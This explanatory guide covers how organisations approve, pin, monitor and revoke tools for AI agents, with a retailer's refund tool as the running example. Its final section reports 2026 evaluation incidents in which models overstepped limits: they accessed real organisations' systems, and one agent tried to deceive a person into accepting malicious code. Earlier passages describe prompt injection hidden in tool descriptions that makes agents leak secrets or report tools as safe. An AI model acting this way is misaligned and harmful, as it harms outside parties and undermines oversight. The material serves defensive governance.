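> The agent may pay refunds that customers are not entitled to, and we may not recover the money. If all limits work and staff stop the tool within half an hour, one incident can cost up to $10,000. If nobody responds for eight hours, it can cost $160,000. Smaller false claims may pass every check. We have not measured how often this happens and will review 100 paid refunds in the first month.

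Each number needs a supporting test, recorded with the date, the tool's version, the result and the tester's name. The $100 comes from the refused call for $101, the 200 from the burst test and the half-hour from the timed drill. Controls the team has promised but not yet built do not reduce the estimate. If the night drill takes 50 minutes instead of 30, the sponsor has to raise the first estimate from $10,000 to about $16,700.

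## Who signs, and what they can decide

The retailer's justification record is ready, so someone has to check it and make a decision. The work has four roles, and the retailer assigns each to a different person.

| Role | What the person does | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Writes the record and answers questions about it | The head of support |
| Technical reviewer | Checks the record against the tool and reports the findings | A security engineer who did not build the tool |
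| Risk owner | Accepts the residual risk and answers for it afterwards | Helen Marsh, the finance director, whose budget pays for wrong refunds |
| Approver | Permits or refuses the tool | The head of security |

### Why the requester cannot approve

Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. In many accounts departments, for example, the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also release the payment. This makes fraud harder and catches honest mistakes. SaaStr mistakenly believed that its agent could change only the development database, and it would still have believed this when approving its own request. The head of support would also have an incentive to approve the refund tool, because they benefit from it immediately while the finance department pays for its errors.

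Having different people request and approve a tool is not enough if the approver works for the requester, because refusing could damage the approver's career. It also fails if the requester has an administrator login and can change the tool's status in the registry.

The risk owner and the approver can be the same person, as in the US government's main model. NIST's SP 800-37, the risk management framework for federal information systems, gives the decision to an authorising official. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* defines this as someone with the authority to "formally assume responsibility" for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a copy of the matching control in SP 800-53, describes them as senior officials who oversee the system's budget or are accountable for the work it supports. They explicitly accept the risk on the basis of agreed controls.

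In SP 800-37, NIST gives the main responsibility for assessing a system's risk to the system's owner and its security and privacy officers, with the authorising official in a supporting role. The current revision also treats responding to the risk, deciding on authorisation and reporting the decision as separate tasks.

NIST designed this process for whole systems, so applying it to one tool is an adaptation. It is useful here because a named person accepts the risk. If a committee approves a tool that then pays $8,000 to a fraudster, each member can say they relied on the others' judgment.

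### Should security have a veto?

Organisations disagree about whether security should be able to refuse a tool or should only advise a business owner, who then decides whether to accept the risk.

The case for having security advise rather than veto is that a security team has a reason to refuse too often. If the retailer's security team turned down the refund tool, the extra staff hours would not come out of the security budget. If the team approved the tool and it failed, the team would probably get the blame. A veto can also make business managers careless, because they may treat anything security approves as security's responsibility. And as Immuta's Michael Scott pointed out, security staff may not know which data a task needs.

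The case for a veto is that a business owner may be accepting a risk on behalf of other people. Customers whose addresses could leak have no say in the decision, and neither do other teams whose systems an attacker could reach through the tool. The manager who signs gets the benefit this quarter and may have changed jobs by the time an incident happens. NIST's model does not remove this problem, because its authorising officials accept risk to individuals and other organisations as well as to their own agency.

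The better arrangement depends on who would bear the loss. Wrong refunds cost the retailer its own money, so the finance director is well placed to accept that risk. A tool that exports customer records puts outsiders at risk, so the case for a security veto is much stronger. For any tool, security should be able to refuse if the record is wrong or a control fails its test, because nobody can properly accept a risk that the record misdescribes. The retailer combines the two arrangements: its head of security can refuse on any of these grounds, and Marsh can appeal to the chief executive.

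### How US agencies sign for high-impact AI

Federal agencies follow a similar mixture under memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy across the government. The memorandum's strictest rules cover high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

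Before an agency deploys such a system, someone in the agency who did not help develop it must review the impact assessment and identify any gaps. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs the assessment. The reviewer can't block the system, but the official can't skip the memorandum's minimum practices, such as testing before deployment. Only the agency's chief AI officer can waive one of those practices, under these rules:

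- The officer must explain in writing why following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.
- The explanation must rest on a risk assessment of that system in its own setting.
- The officer cannot delegate the decision to more junior staff and must recertify the waiver every year.
- The agency must send OMB the scope, justification and evidence within 30 days, and publish a summary where law and policy allow.

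A waiver excuses a system from a safeguard without requiring a replacement. A justification record is a request for permission to use a tool, and it includes an explanation of what will replace the missing safeguard. The waiver rules are stricter about disclosure, however, and a company could copy that part by letting all its staff read the list of exceptions.

The memorandum still appears to be in force, and no replacement is known. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reported in October 2026 that a revised Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directive refers to the memorandum for the definition of high-impact AI.

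Agencies have rarely used the waivers. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices and reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that most inventories did not mention waivers. The Energy Department had one of the few in use, which exempted a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from the independent review. The department had labelled that tool as not high-impact, so the waiver may have had little effect.

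Agencies could also free a system from all the minimum practices at once by reclassifying it from high-impact to not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two deployed systems, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with one. The new labels may be correct.

The DHS directive goes further than M-25-21 by letting the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including bans on particular uses. The officer must document the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects that any competent officer could assemble a justification. Their objections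 also apply to tool approvals, where a written reason is a weak safeguard if the decision-maker writes it and nobody else has to read it.

### The review, step by step

The retailer's security engineer checks the tier first, because a tool in the wrong tier can skip the rest of the review. She looks at the payment account's permissions rather than the tool's description, and confirms that the tool needs a full justification. She also notes that the $100 limit exists only in the refund server.

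Next she tests the need, and confirms from the ticket system that there are about 3,000 requests a month. She also counts how many arrive at night, because the overnight wait is one of the sponsor's main reasons for rejecting drafts. Of the 2,400 requests for small refunds, only 500 arrive when nobody is on duty.

That number leads the engineer to consider an alternative the sponsor did not list, in which staff would approve drafts during the day and the agent would pay small refunds by itself only at night. The head of support replies that this would save about 17 of the 80 staff hours. The engineer sees a worse problem, which is that the agent would be acting alone when nobody could stop it quickly. She drops the idea but records it and her reason, so that the next reviewer does not have to work through it again.

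Then she inspects the evidence for the controls and repeats the important tests herself. The server refuses a refund of $101. It also refuses the 201st refund in an hour, but the count starts again when she opens a second session. The record's estimate that at most $10,000 could be lost in half an hour is based on 100 refunds, half the hourly limit. But a faulty agent could make all 200 in the first few minutes, so even with the session fault fixed, the loss could reach $20,000.

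She sends these findings to Marsh and the head of security, who can choose among five outcomes.

| Outcome | When it fits | What it would mean for issue_refund |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The need is weak, or the remaining loss is unacceptable | Staff keep processing refunds |
| A narrower tool | Less authority would meet the need | The agent drafts every refund |
| A limited trial | The decision depends on something nobody has measured | The agent pays refunds up to $20 for four weeks |
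| Approval with conditions | The remaining faults are specific and the team can fix them | The tool goes live after the server passes a new test |
| Escalation | The risk owner and approver disagree, or the loss exceeds what the risk owner may accept | The chief executive reads both arguments and decides |

A signer who refuses a request should tell the sponsor what evidence would change the decision. A trial needs an end date and a result that would stop it, or it can become permanent without anyone approving it. M-25-21 exempts pilots from its minimum practices only if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies must still apply the practices to exempt pilots where practicable.

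Conditions have to be testable. "Monitor refunds closely" is useless as a condition because nobody could show that the team had broken it.

### The decision on the refund tool

Drafts are the serious alternative. Compared with them, the proposed tool saves 80 staff hours a month. If an hour costs the retailer $25, that is worth $2,000. The 2,400 small refunds average $40, so wrong payments would cancel the saving at this error rate:

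$2,000 ÷ (2,400 × $40) = 2.1%

The error rate includes only mistakes that staff would have caught in a draft. The calculation also leaves out the value to customers of a faster refund, which is the sponsor's best remaining argument. But nobody knows yet whether the agent's error rate is 1% or 5%, and whether the tool is worth having depends on which it is.

The sponsor offered to check 100 paid refunds in the first month, which is too few. If the agent were wrong 5% of the time, a random sample of 100 would contain two errors or fewer about 12% of the time, and the tool would look acceptable. Checking 300 refunds and allowing at most six errors would reduce the chance of passing a tool with that error rate to below 1%.

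A trial limited to $20 refunds would say little about larger claims, so Marsh and the head of security choose approval with conditions. The entry reads:

> The refund tool was approved with conditions on 11 January 2027. The agent may refund the signed-in customer's own orders, up to $100 per refund. Before launch, the server must enforce limits of 20 refunds in any hour and $8,000 in any 24 hours, counted across all sessions, and the security engineer must repeat the burst test. Within six weeks of launch, finance staff must check 300 paid refunds chosen at random. If more than six were wrong, all refunds become drafts. Some risk remains. One incident can cost up to $2,000 if staff stop the tool within half an hour, or $8,000 if nobody responds overnight, and some false claims may pass every check. The risk owner is Helen Marsh, finance director. The approval expires on 30 June 2027.

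By signing, Marsh also grants an exception to the retailer's rule that a person approves every payment. She can do this because the finance department owns that rule. The head of support could not have granted the exception, however good the case for it.

Finance staff who review the sample should catch duplicate payments, wrong amounts and refunds for parcels that the courier says arrived intact. They will not catch a customer who lied convincingly about a broken vase, because they will see the same records as the agent.

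### What two products ask the approver to read

Commercial products already include an approval step for MCP servers. Microsoft documents one in the Microsoft 365 admin center, as a preview feature for servers that an organisation brings in itself. ServiceNow's *MCP server approval request* describes another, in software that large organisations use to manage their AI systems. ServiceNow has also announced approval of individual tools, which its employee MdKamranA described as "coming soon" in the April 2026 post *Your Agents Trust Every Tool They're Given. Should They?*.

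| | Microsoft 365 | ServiceNow, whole server | ServiceNow, individual tools (as announced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An administrator who can grant consent for the whole organisation | An "AI steward" | An "AI steward" |
| What they read | The server's name, publisher, requester, request date and declared tools | The server's details | Each tool's description and risk signals |
| What they approve | The whole server | The whole server | Selected tools on the server |
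| Written reason | No field described | Closing notes, which the instructions do not call compulsory | None described |

In Microsoft's process, a developer registers the server and lists its tools. An administrator approves or rejects the request, then consents to the permissions the server needs. Agents cannot use the server until the administrator has given both approval and consent. According to the documentation, which describes no rule against approving one's own request, administrators may also register servers. An organisation that wants separation of duties should therefore check whether its settings enforce it.

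Some organisations may not use the approval step. Pleo, which offers its own MCP server, tells customers that many Microsoft set-ups let people add such servers to agents without an administrator's approval.

ServiceNow separates the roles more clearly. According to ServiceNow's *AI Gateway*, one role configures servers and another, the AI steward, manages approvals. The steward chooses a risk classification, may ask other stewards to evaluate the server, and enters closing notes with the decision.

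Approving individual tools would fix a weakness of both whole-server processes. MdKamranA gives the example of a payroll server with one tool that shows a payslip and another that changes the account an employee's salary goes to. A steward could enable only the payslip tool, and the gateway would block calls to the other. ServiceNow also planned to scan tool descriptions for hidden instructions and automatically disable suspicious tools. The steward could override the scan for business reasons, and later scans would leave the override in place. Such an override deserves a written reason more than almost any other decision in the process, but the post does not mention one.

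It is not clear how much of this ServiceNow has released. Its later release notes list a related control, policies that grant each client access to specific tools, but they do not show that stewards can approve tools as the post described.

None of these screens, as described, has a field for business need, alternatives or residual risk. The retailer would have to keep its justification record elsewhere and put the record's number in the closing notes. For Microsoft's product, the retailer could tell administrators to approve nothing without a signed record. That fits Microsoft's advice in *Activate Approved MCP Servers and Manage Tool Access*, which treats the admin center as the place to carry out a policy the organisation has already defined.

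### Small firms

A company with eight employees may have no security team, but it can still stop people from approving their own tools. One founder can review the other's request if the reviewer had no part in developing the tool, which is the test in M-25-21. That founder can also act as risk owner and approver. If neither founder can judge the technical evidence, the company can pay an outside specialist for a few hours to test the tool's limits and permissions.

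Someone who works alone cannot sign off a tool in this sense, because there is no second person. The best substitute is a limit that another company enforces, such as a daily cap at the payment provider. Small firms should also prefer tools that only read data or write drafts, since they have fewer people to notice a problem or deal with it.

### Emergency approvals

Sometimes an emergency leaves no time for a full review. Suppose a retailer's heaters start catching fire and it has to refund 5,000 buyers over a weekend. The head of support calls the approver on duty, who permits the agent to issue refunds for that one product until Monday evening. They write down the purpose, the limits and both their names before the tool goes live, and complete the rest of the record within two working days.

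When a request is urgent, the written justification can come later, but a second person should still approve the tool before it is used. Urgent requests are more likely to contain mistakes, and an attacker who wants a dangerous tool approved has good reason to make the request sound urgent. The approval should also expire automatically, since a team that still needs the tool when it expires will have had time to request a normal review.

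Turning a tool off should be easier than turning it on. In ServiceNow's product, a steward can pause all traffic to a server that looks malicious and resume it later. The retailer could let anyone on the support or security rota stop refunds without asking permission, because a mistaken stop only delays some payments.

### Reviews drafted by AI

A busy reviewer may ask a language model to read the justification record and draft the findings. An August 2026 memorandum from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) addresses a similar use of AI in hiring. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that AI may summarise applications if the official reads the underlying record and bases the decision on it. If the official only approves the AI's output, OPM treats that output as a principal basis for the decision, and the stricter rules for high-impact AI apply.

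The same test works for tool reviews. A model could help by comparing the permissions in the record with those in the payment account, or by listing questions the sponsor has not answered. The reviewer still has to open the account settings and run the burst test. The refund record showed a limit of 200 an hour and a passed test, and a model that read only that record could not have detected that a second session reset the count.

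The reviewing model is also vulnerable to prompt injection, since a malicious supplier could put instructions in a tool's description for any AI reviewer to report the tool as safe. The model should therefore not be able to change a tool's status, and the human reviewer should record at least one test they ran themselves, with its result.

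## Keeping the approval tied to the tool that was approved

The refund tool's approval sets its limits and expiry date, but it is only a registry entry. Suppose a developer had connected the support agent to an early copy of the refund server for testing and never removed the connection. The agent could keep refunding any order up to $500 through that copy, and the signed entry would not block the payments.

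To prevent this, the retailer has to make unapproved tools unreachable. Only the approved server should hold the payment credentials, the agent should be able to connect only to the gateway and the model provider, and the gateway should refuse any tool that has no current approval. Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design is similar. The agent has no network route to the server that controls the cluster, so its requests have to pass through the gateway to tool servers that hold the credentials.

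### AWS's design, step by step

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has published a design that connects the registry to what agents can actually call. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* lists a registry kept as a static document among the common mistakes, because agents can bypass it. For the refund tool, the design would work like this:

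1. The security team writes a registry entry with the tool's name, approved version, required permissions, data classification, review date and expiry date.
2. The team adds the refund server to the gateway as a target, AWS's term for a service that the gateway offers to agents as tools.
3. The team writes a policy in Cedar, a language for authorisation rules. The policy denies every call by default, and one rule permits the support agent to call issue_refund.
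4. The team pins the version, so that agents keep using the approved release when a newer one comes out. For developers' own machines, AWS suggests a file of approved servers and versions. The developers' software downloads the file at start-up and then typically every 24 hours, and blocks any server that is not in it.
5. An automated check looks for drift, which here means an agent whose configuration refers to a tool the registry does not approve. If it finds one, it sends a notification.
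6. After the expiry date, an automated process removes the tool from the gateway and the developers' file, and updates the agents' configurations.

The policy in step 3 is essential because the gateway does not restrict agents by itself. AWS warns that a new target is immediately available to any agent that reaches the gateway. Without the policy, the retailer's marketing agent could start issuing refunds as soon as the support agent could. AWS lists adding gateway targets as the second implementation step and the default-deny policy as the sixth, so a team that followed that order could leave its tools open to every agent until the policy was in place. Writing the policy first would be safer.

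The drift check compares agents' configurations with the registry but does not examine the tool itself, so it would not detect a change to the refund server if the server kept its name. The registry entry also has no fields for the business need or the risk owner. The retailer could add its justification record number to the entry so that anyone who finds the tool can also find the reasons for it.

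### Fingerprinting

Fingerprinting detects changes in a tool's published definition. When the approver signs, the gateway calculates and stores a short code:

fingerprint = H(name, description, input schema)

H is the same kind of hash function that OpenPort uses for drafts. The gateway repeats the calculation whenever the server sends its list of tools. If the result differs from the stored code, the gateway blocks the tool until someone has looked at the change.

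Podala Narasimha describes an attack that a fingerprint check would catch. A company approves a third-party server, and months later the server's operator rewrites a tool's description to instruct the agent to read a secret from a configuration file and include it in an argument when it calls the tool. The fingerprint no longer matches, so the gateway quarantines the server.

Harmless-looking updates can matter too. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands. Version 0.1.35 added a "shell" argument. Every old call still worked, but the agent could now choose which program would interpret its command, so a company's rule about permitted commands might no longer restrict what the agent could run.

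Ameur and colleagues also examined eight MCP clients, development kits and scanners in September 2026. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for a new approval when a tool's schema changed to accept more. VS Code, for instance, keeps the approval after such a change because it ties approvals to an identifier derived from the tool's name. A company that wants fingerprinting will probably have to add it at the gateway.

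The main drawback is the number of false alarms. Ameur and colleagues counted how many new approvals different rules would have required for existing tools, using 604 releases of 39 public servers from January 2025 to September 2026.

| When the approval reopens | New approvals | Changes that escape review |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | New behaviour behind the same definition |
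| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | The same, plus rewritten descriptions |
| Only changes that break old calls | 617 | The same, plus 412 that let agents send more than before |
| Only changes that may let agents send more than before | 645 | New behaviour and rewritten descriptions |

The last row is the rule that Ameur and colleagues propose. Roughly, the old approval stands if

inputs allowed after the update ⊆ inputs allowed before the update

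where ⊆ means that the first set lies entirely within the second. If the refund server's schema lowered the maximum from $100 to $50, the approval would stand. If it added an argument for the card that receives the money, the approval would reopen.

This rule needs slightly more approvals than the one about broken calls, and it catches all 412 changes that the other rule lets through. At least 76 of those gave the agent real additional authority, such as choosing a web address to receive data. But this rule ignores descriptions, where Podala Narasimha's attacker hid the instruction. Fingerprinting descriptions as well would raise the total to roughly 1,450 or more.

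The sample consists of official servers and popular third-party ones, so these totals don't predict an ordinary company's workload. Still, Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 questions in 21 months encourage rubber-stamping. A company can reduce the number of questions by upgrading less often, because it only has to review the releases it installs, but it will then get security fixes later.

### The postmark-mcp backdoor

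A fingerprint of the definition would have missed the best-known attack of this kind. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service, was secretly copying every message to the package developer's address. According to Koi, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the address in the blind-copy field. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious software, also lists 1.0.16 as the first bad version.

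Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* compares the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and finds no notable difference except the added blind-copy line, which is inside the function that sends the email. The tool's schema has no blind-copy field, so an agent reading the definition would have seen nothing new.

Some of the publicity overstated the attack's scale and how long the package was clean beforehand. Koi describes a tool that can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, but Snyk dates the first release to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, so the clean period lasted about two days. Koi also reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that about 300 organisations were using the package. The Hacker News (2025) puts total downloads at 1,643, and neither download count shows how many companies sent real email through it. Postmark says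 it had nothing to do with the package, which was impersonating it.

An organisation that had approved and pinned version 1.0.15 would not have received the extra line. But pinning only preserves what the reviewer approved. If the review had happened three days after the first release, the pin would have kept the malicious version in place unless the reviewer had caught it by reading the code or checking the email logs after a test message. Blocking unfamiliar internet addresses might not have helped, because the server sent the message through Postmark's legitimate service, which delivered the copy.

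The pin also has to identify the exact code that was approved. In the code that Snyk published from version 1.0.18, the server identifies itself to clients as version 1.0.0. A gateway that relied on this number would have detected no change between versions. The package also accepts a range of versions for its dependencies, so reinstalling version 1.0.15 a month later could bring in different code. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on MCP systems, includes dependencies that turn malicious after an audit. Podala Narasimha proposes packaging the server with its dependencies and pinning a hash of the whole package.

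Going back to an older version of a tool needs approval too. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) tested two releases of GitHub's MCP server by asking each to create a code repository without specifying whether it should be private. Version 1.4 made the repository private, and version 1.3 made it public. A team that approved version 1.4 and returned to 1.3 during an outage could publish its code by making the same call.

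### Remote servers

A company cannot pin the code of a server that runs on someone else's computers. *ETDI* (2025) illustrates this with a tool that changes a user's desktop wallpaper. Weeks after the user approves it, the provider alters the code on its own server, and the tool does something malicious the next time it runs. The tool's fingerprint may still match the approved one after such a change. In Ameur and colleagues' staged tests, tools whose behaviour changed while their schemas stayed the same got past every rule, including the strictest.

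The server's address can change as well. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or addresses, and 370 had moved a remote service to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine and does not claim that they were malicious, but neither the registry nor an agent's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review could be out of date on the day someone signed it.

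Kraishan recommends asking for consent again whenever the host changes, which a gateway can enforce by storing the approved host. Safeguards against changes behind the same host are weaker. The company can repeat its test calls every week with dummy data, but a malicious operator could treat dummy data differently. It can also ask the supplier for notice of changes, but this helps only if the supplier is honest. The most reliable option is often for the company to run its own copy of the server, as AWS suggests for large organisations, because it can then pin the version. If that is impossible, the approver should assume the supplier may do anything with the data the tool receives, and decide whether that would be acceptable.

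### How an approval ages

An approval can become wrong even if nobody changes the tool. In the procurement scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies, an organisation checks an agent's permissions only at deployment, and an attacker later approves payments through a compromised low-risk tool. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions, and this delays detection.

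The agent's broad access was a mistake from the start, but it became more dangerous as other agents began to depend on this one. A fingerprint would not have shown that. The agencies recommend evaluating agents under changes in tools, models and access to resources, and automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They do not set out when to reopen the approval of a single tool. The retailer could use these events:

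| Event | Example for issue_refund | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New version, definition or host | An update adds an argument for the card that receives the money | The differences, and the tests of each limit |
| New permissions | The payment account can now issue gift cards | The largest possible loss |
| New model | The support agent moves to a cheaper model | Its error rate and resistance to prompt injection |
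| New companion tool | The agent can now edit delivery records | Whether it can create the evidence for a refund |
| New user group | Business customers start using the agent | The size and number of likely claims |
| Incident | Forty refunds go to one address overnight | Which control failed, and whether others share the fault |
| Expiry | The approval reaches 30 June 2027 | Whether the business still needs the tool |

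The reviewer needs to recheck only the parts of the record that the event affects. For example, a new model could invalidate the sample of 300 payments that finance staff checked, but it does not change how many customers ask for refunds.

In practice, the people who cause these events may not know that a record exists. The team that gives the agent access to delivery records may never have heard of the refund approval. The retailer can rely less on memory by limiting the gateway's permission to one agent, one model and one version of the tool. If the support team changes the model, the gateway blocks refunds until someone updates the permission. New companion tools already pass through the registry, which could list the other approvals for the same agent and notify their owners.

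The old version of the tool can keep running while an update waits for approval. After an incident, the retailer should turn the tool off or switch all refunds to drafts before investigating. A warning should go out a month before an approval expires, or the support team may lose the tool by accident and press for an emergency extension.

### Revoking an approval

Marking a tool "revoked" in the registry has as little effect on its own as marking it "approved". The postmark-mcp developer deleted the package from the public download site after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept running. Snyk advised users to uninstall the package, replace the Postmark credentials it had used and any passwords that might have been in emails sent through it, and search their email logs for the outside address.

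To revoke the refund tool, the retailer should block it at the gateway first, because that takes effect at once. Removing a server from AWS's file for developers also makes their software shut down any installed copy, but software that refreshes the file every 24 hours could take up to a day to do so. The retailer should then cancel the payment credentials, in case an agent has another route to the provider.

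Some refunds may be in progress when the tool stops. For the similar problem of shutting down an agent, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) recommends cancelling outstanding tool requests, revoking tokens, closing sessions and saving a final record. If a request can no longer be cancelled, the system should record how to deal with its effects. For the retailer, that means listing the payments that had already reached the provider and the drafts that staff still have to decide on.

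AWS recommends automatic notifications when an agent's configuration breaks the rules, but does not specify who should receive them. At the retailer, these people need to know about a revocation:

- The head of support has to arrange for staff to process refunds by hand.
- Helen Marsh, the risk owner, needs an estimate of the loss and confirmation that it has stopped growing.
- Teams whose agents use the same server need to know why their calls are failing, so that they don't connect to it some other way.
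- The legal team has to decide whether to inform customers or a regulator if personal data has leaked.

The agent also needs a clear error message and an instruction to pass refund requests to a person. Otherwise it may keep retrying the call or promise customers refunds that nobody is processing.

### Is approval of a whole tool too coarse?

The objection to this approach is that a tool is the wrong thing to approve. A $5 refund and a $500 refund use the same tool. Podala Narasimha calls lists of permitted tools "necessary but insufficient" because the harm can lie in the arguments passed to the tool. On this view, the organisation should focus on checking every call against a policy as it happens, and signing off on the tool adds little.

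The objection is correct about where much of the harm occurs, and an approval that said only "issue_refund: yes" would be nearly useless. But a call-level policy needs limits, and software cannot decide how much money the retailer is willing to lose, so someone has to choose $100 rather than $500 for reasons that another person can examine. Sharma and Shah argue that systems in which agents discover new tools need a privileged admission step before anyone uses those tools. That step ties each tool to a defined scope, and the resulting permission can specify ranges for the tool's arguments, a time window and whether a human must approve. The refund tool's sign-off serves much the same purpose as this step.

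The policy can also be wrong. Podala Narasimha's permissions table lets agents change a development system automatically, but his sample policy permits disruptive actions such as scaling only in production, after human approval, and would refuse them in development. This mistake is on the safe side, and he presents his policies as illustrations. It would be just as easy to write a policy that permits too much, and a second person comparing the policy with the justification record might find the mistake.

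Call-level policies also depend on the tool staying the same. The gateway would have allowed every postmark-mcp call, because the agent supplied an ordinary recipient, subject and message, and the server added the hidden copy afterwards. When Desktop Commander let agents choose the command interpreter, a policy written for the old version could stop working without anyone editing it. A company that relies more on rules about arguments therefore has more reason to pin the tool version it wrote them for.

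The objection is strongest for a general-purpose shell. Reviewers who pin the shell's version still know almost nothing about what an agent will do with it, and no list of forbidden commands is likely to be complete. The approval has to cover the sandbox instead, including its files, credentials and network access, and a change to any of those should reopen the record even if the shell hasn't changed.

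## Internet access for models under test: the 2026 laboratory incidents

A sandbox's network access is easy to overlook because a shell tool has the same name, description and input schema whether or not its sandbox connects to the internet. In 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each reported that models under test had acted against real organisations online. AISI had connected the models to the internet on purpose, whereas Anthropic had not meant to.

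Both laboratories were running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack. The model gets a simulated network and a task, such as finding a hidden piece of data, and works alone for hours. Evaluators often switch off the filters that block hacking in the public version of a model, because these would hide what it can do. With a shell, a live internet connection and no filters, a model can contact strangers and run programs against their systems. The decision procedure for tools requires a full justification for this combination.

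### Anthropic's unintended connection

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment meant to isolate them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Those six runs affected three organisations.

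All six took place in test environments from a partner company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection until the July review. In one incident, a model obtained several hundred rows of live data from a database. In another, a model's code ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic could initially contact only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

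Nobody had approved internet access for these tests, because nobody knew the models had it. A justification record would have been little help by itself, because whoever wrote it would probably have put "no internet access" and been wrong, as SaaStr was about its development database. The missing step was to check the environment before each run by trying to reach an outside address from every machine in the test and confirming that the attempt failed. Anthropic says that validating every internet path beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped expose the problem sooner.

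The July count was too low. In September Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The first review had covered the runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, but it missed a set of runs that also had access. So even a company actively looking for stray connections did not have a complete list of its connected tests. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. Anthropic found no other case as severe.

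Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. Its researchers replayed parts of the run by Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, with stronger signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Describing the environment accurately to a model is therefore a poor substitute for cutting off its internet access. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

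### AISI's deliberate connection

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a real person into accepting malicious code, but the person refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

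These figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. The rates are weak evidence of how either model behaves in general, because the runs were not independent: some agents found and used material an earlier agent had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. The rates cannot be compared with Anthropic's seven runs, because 141,006 is the number of runs Anthropic checked, not the number with a working connection.

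AISI chose to grant the access, so the question here is whether its justification was good enough. The public summary gives AISI's reasoning after the event but does not show what anyone wrote down beforehand. The table below is not a reconstruction of AISI's paperwork.

| Part of a justification record | AISI's explanation after the incident | What a reviewer could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Agents had to download tools, and the test should match what a capable human attacker can do | Which tools, and from which sites? |
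| Alternatives | AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations | Why not in this one? |
| Controls | A sandbox kept agents away from AISI's other systems, and general security monitoring was running | Who will notice if an agent contacts an outsider? |
| Residual risk | AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough | Is it still acceptable for Mythos 5? |

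An agent that needs tools can get them from a local copy or a short list of permitted sites. Realism is a better argument for an open connection, since human attackers use the internet and an offline test may understate what a model can do. But the agent was supposed to attack a simulated network, and nothing AISI has published suggests that the test required the ability to message strangers.

The case looks weakest on alternatives, because AISI used stricter network controls elsewhere. The sandbox protected AISI better than it protected the public. No agent tried to break into AISI's other systems, but the sandbox did nothing to protect people the agents could reach through the open connection. Staff ended every run within an hour of the security alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun three days earlier. According to Out-Law, AISI's technical report acknowledges that nobody had explicitly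 told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

AISI had also switched off the developers' filters. Each choice had a reason, and AISI says both were common practice in evaluations of this kind, but together they removed two of the main safeguards. Anthropic's July report says that running a model without its filters is safe only if the test is properly contained, so a reviewer who considered the filters and the internet connection separately could have missed the problem.

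A written justification might not have prevented the incident. AISI did not expect agents to target real people, so a sponsor could have left that risk out and a reviewer could have agreed. But a reviewer could have asked which sites the agent needed without predicting deception. A rule requiring approvals to be reviewed whenever the model changes would also have forced someone to reconsider a judgement made for weaker models.

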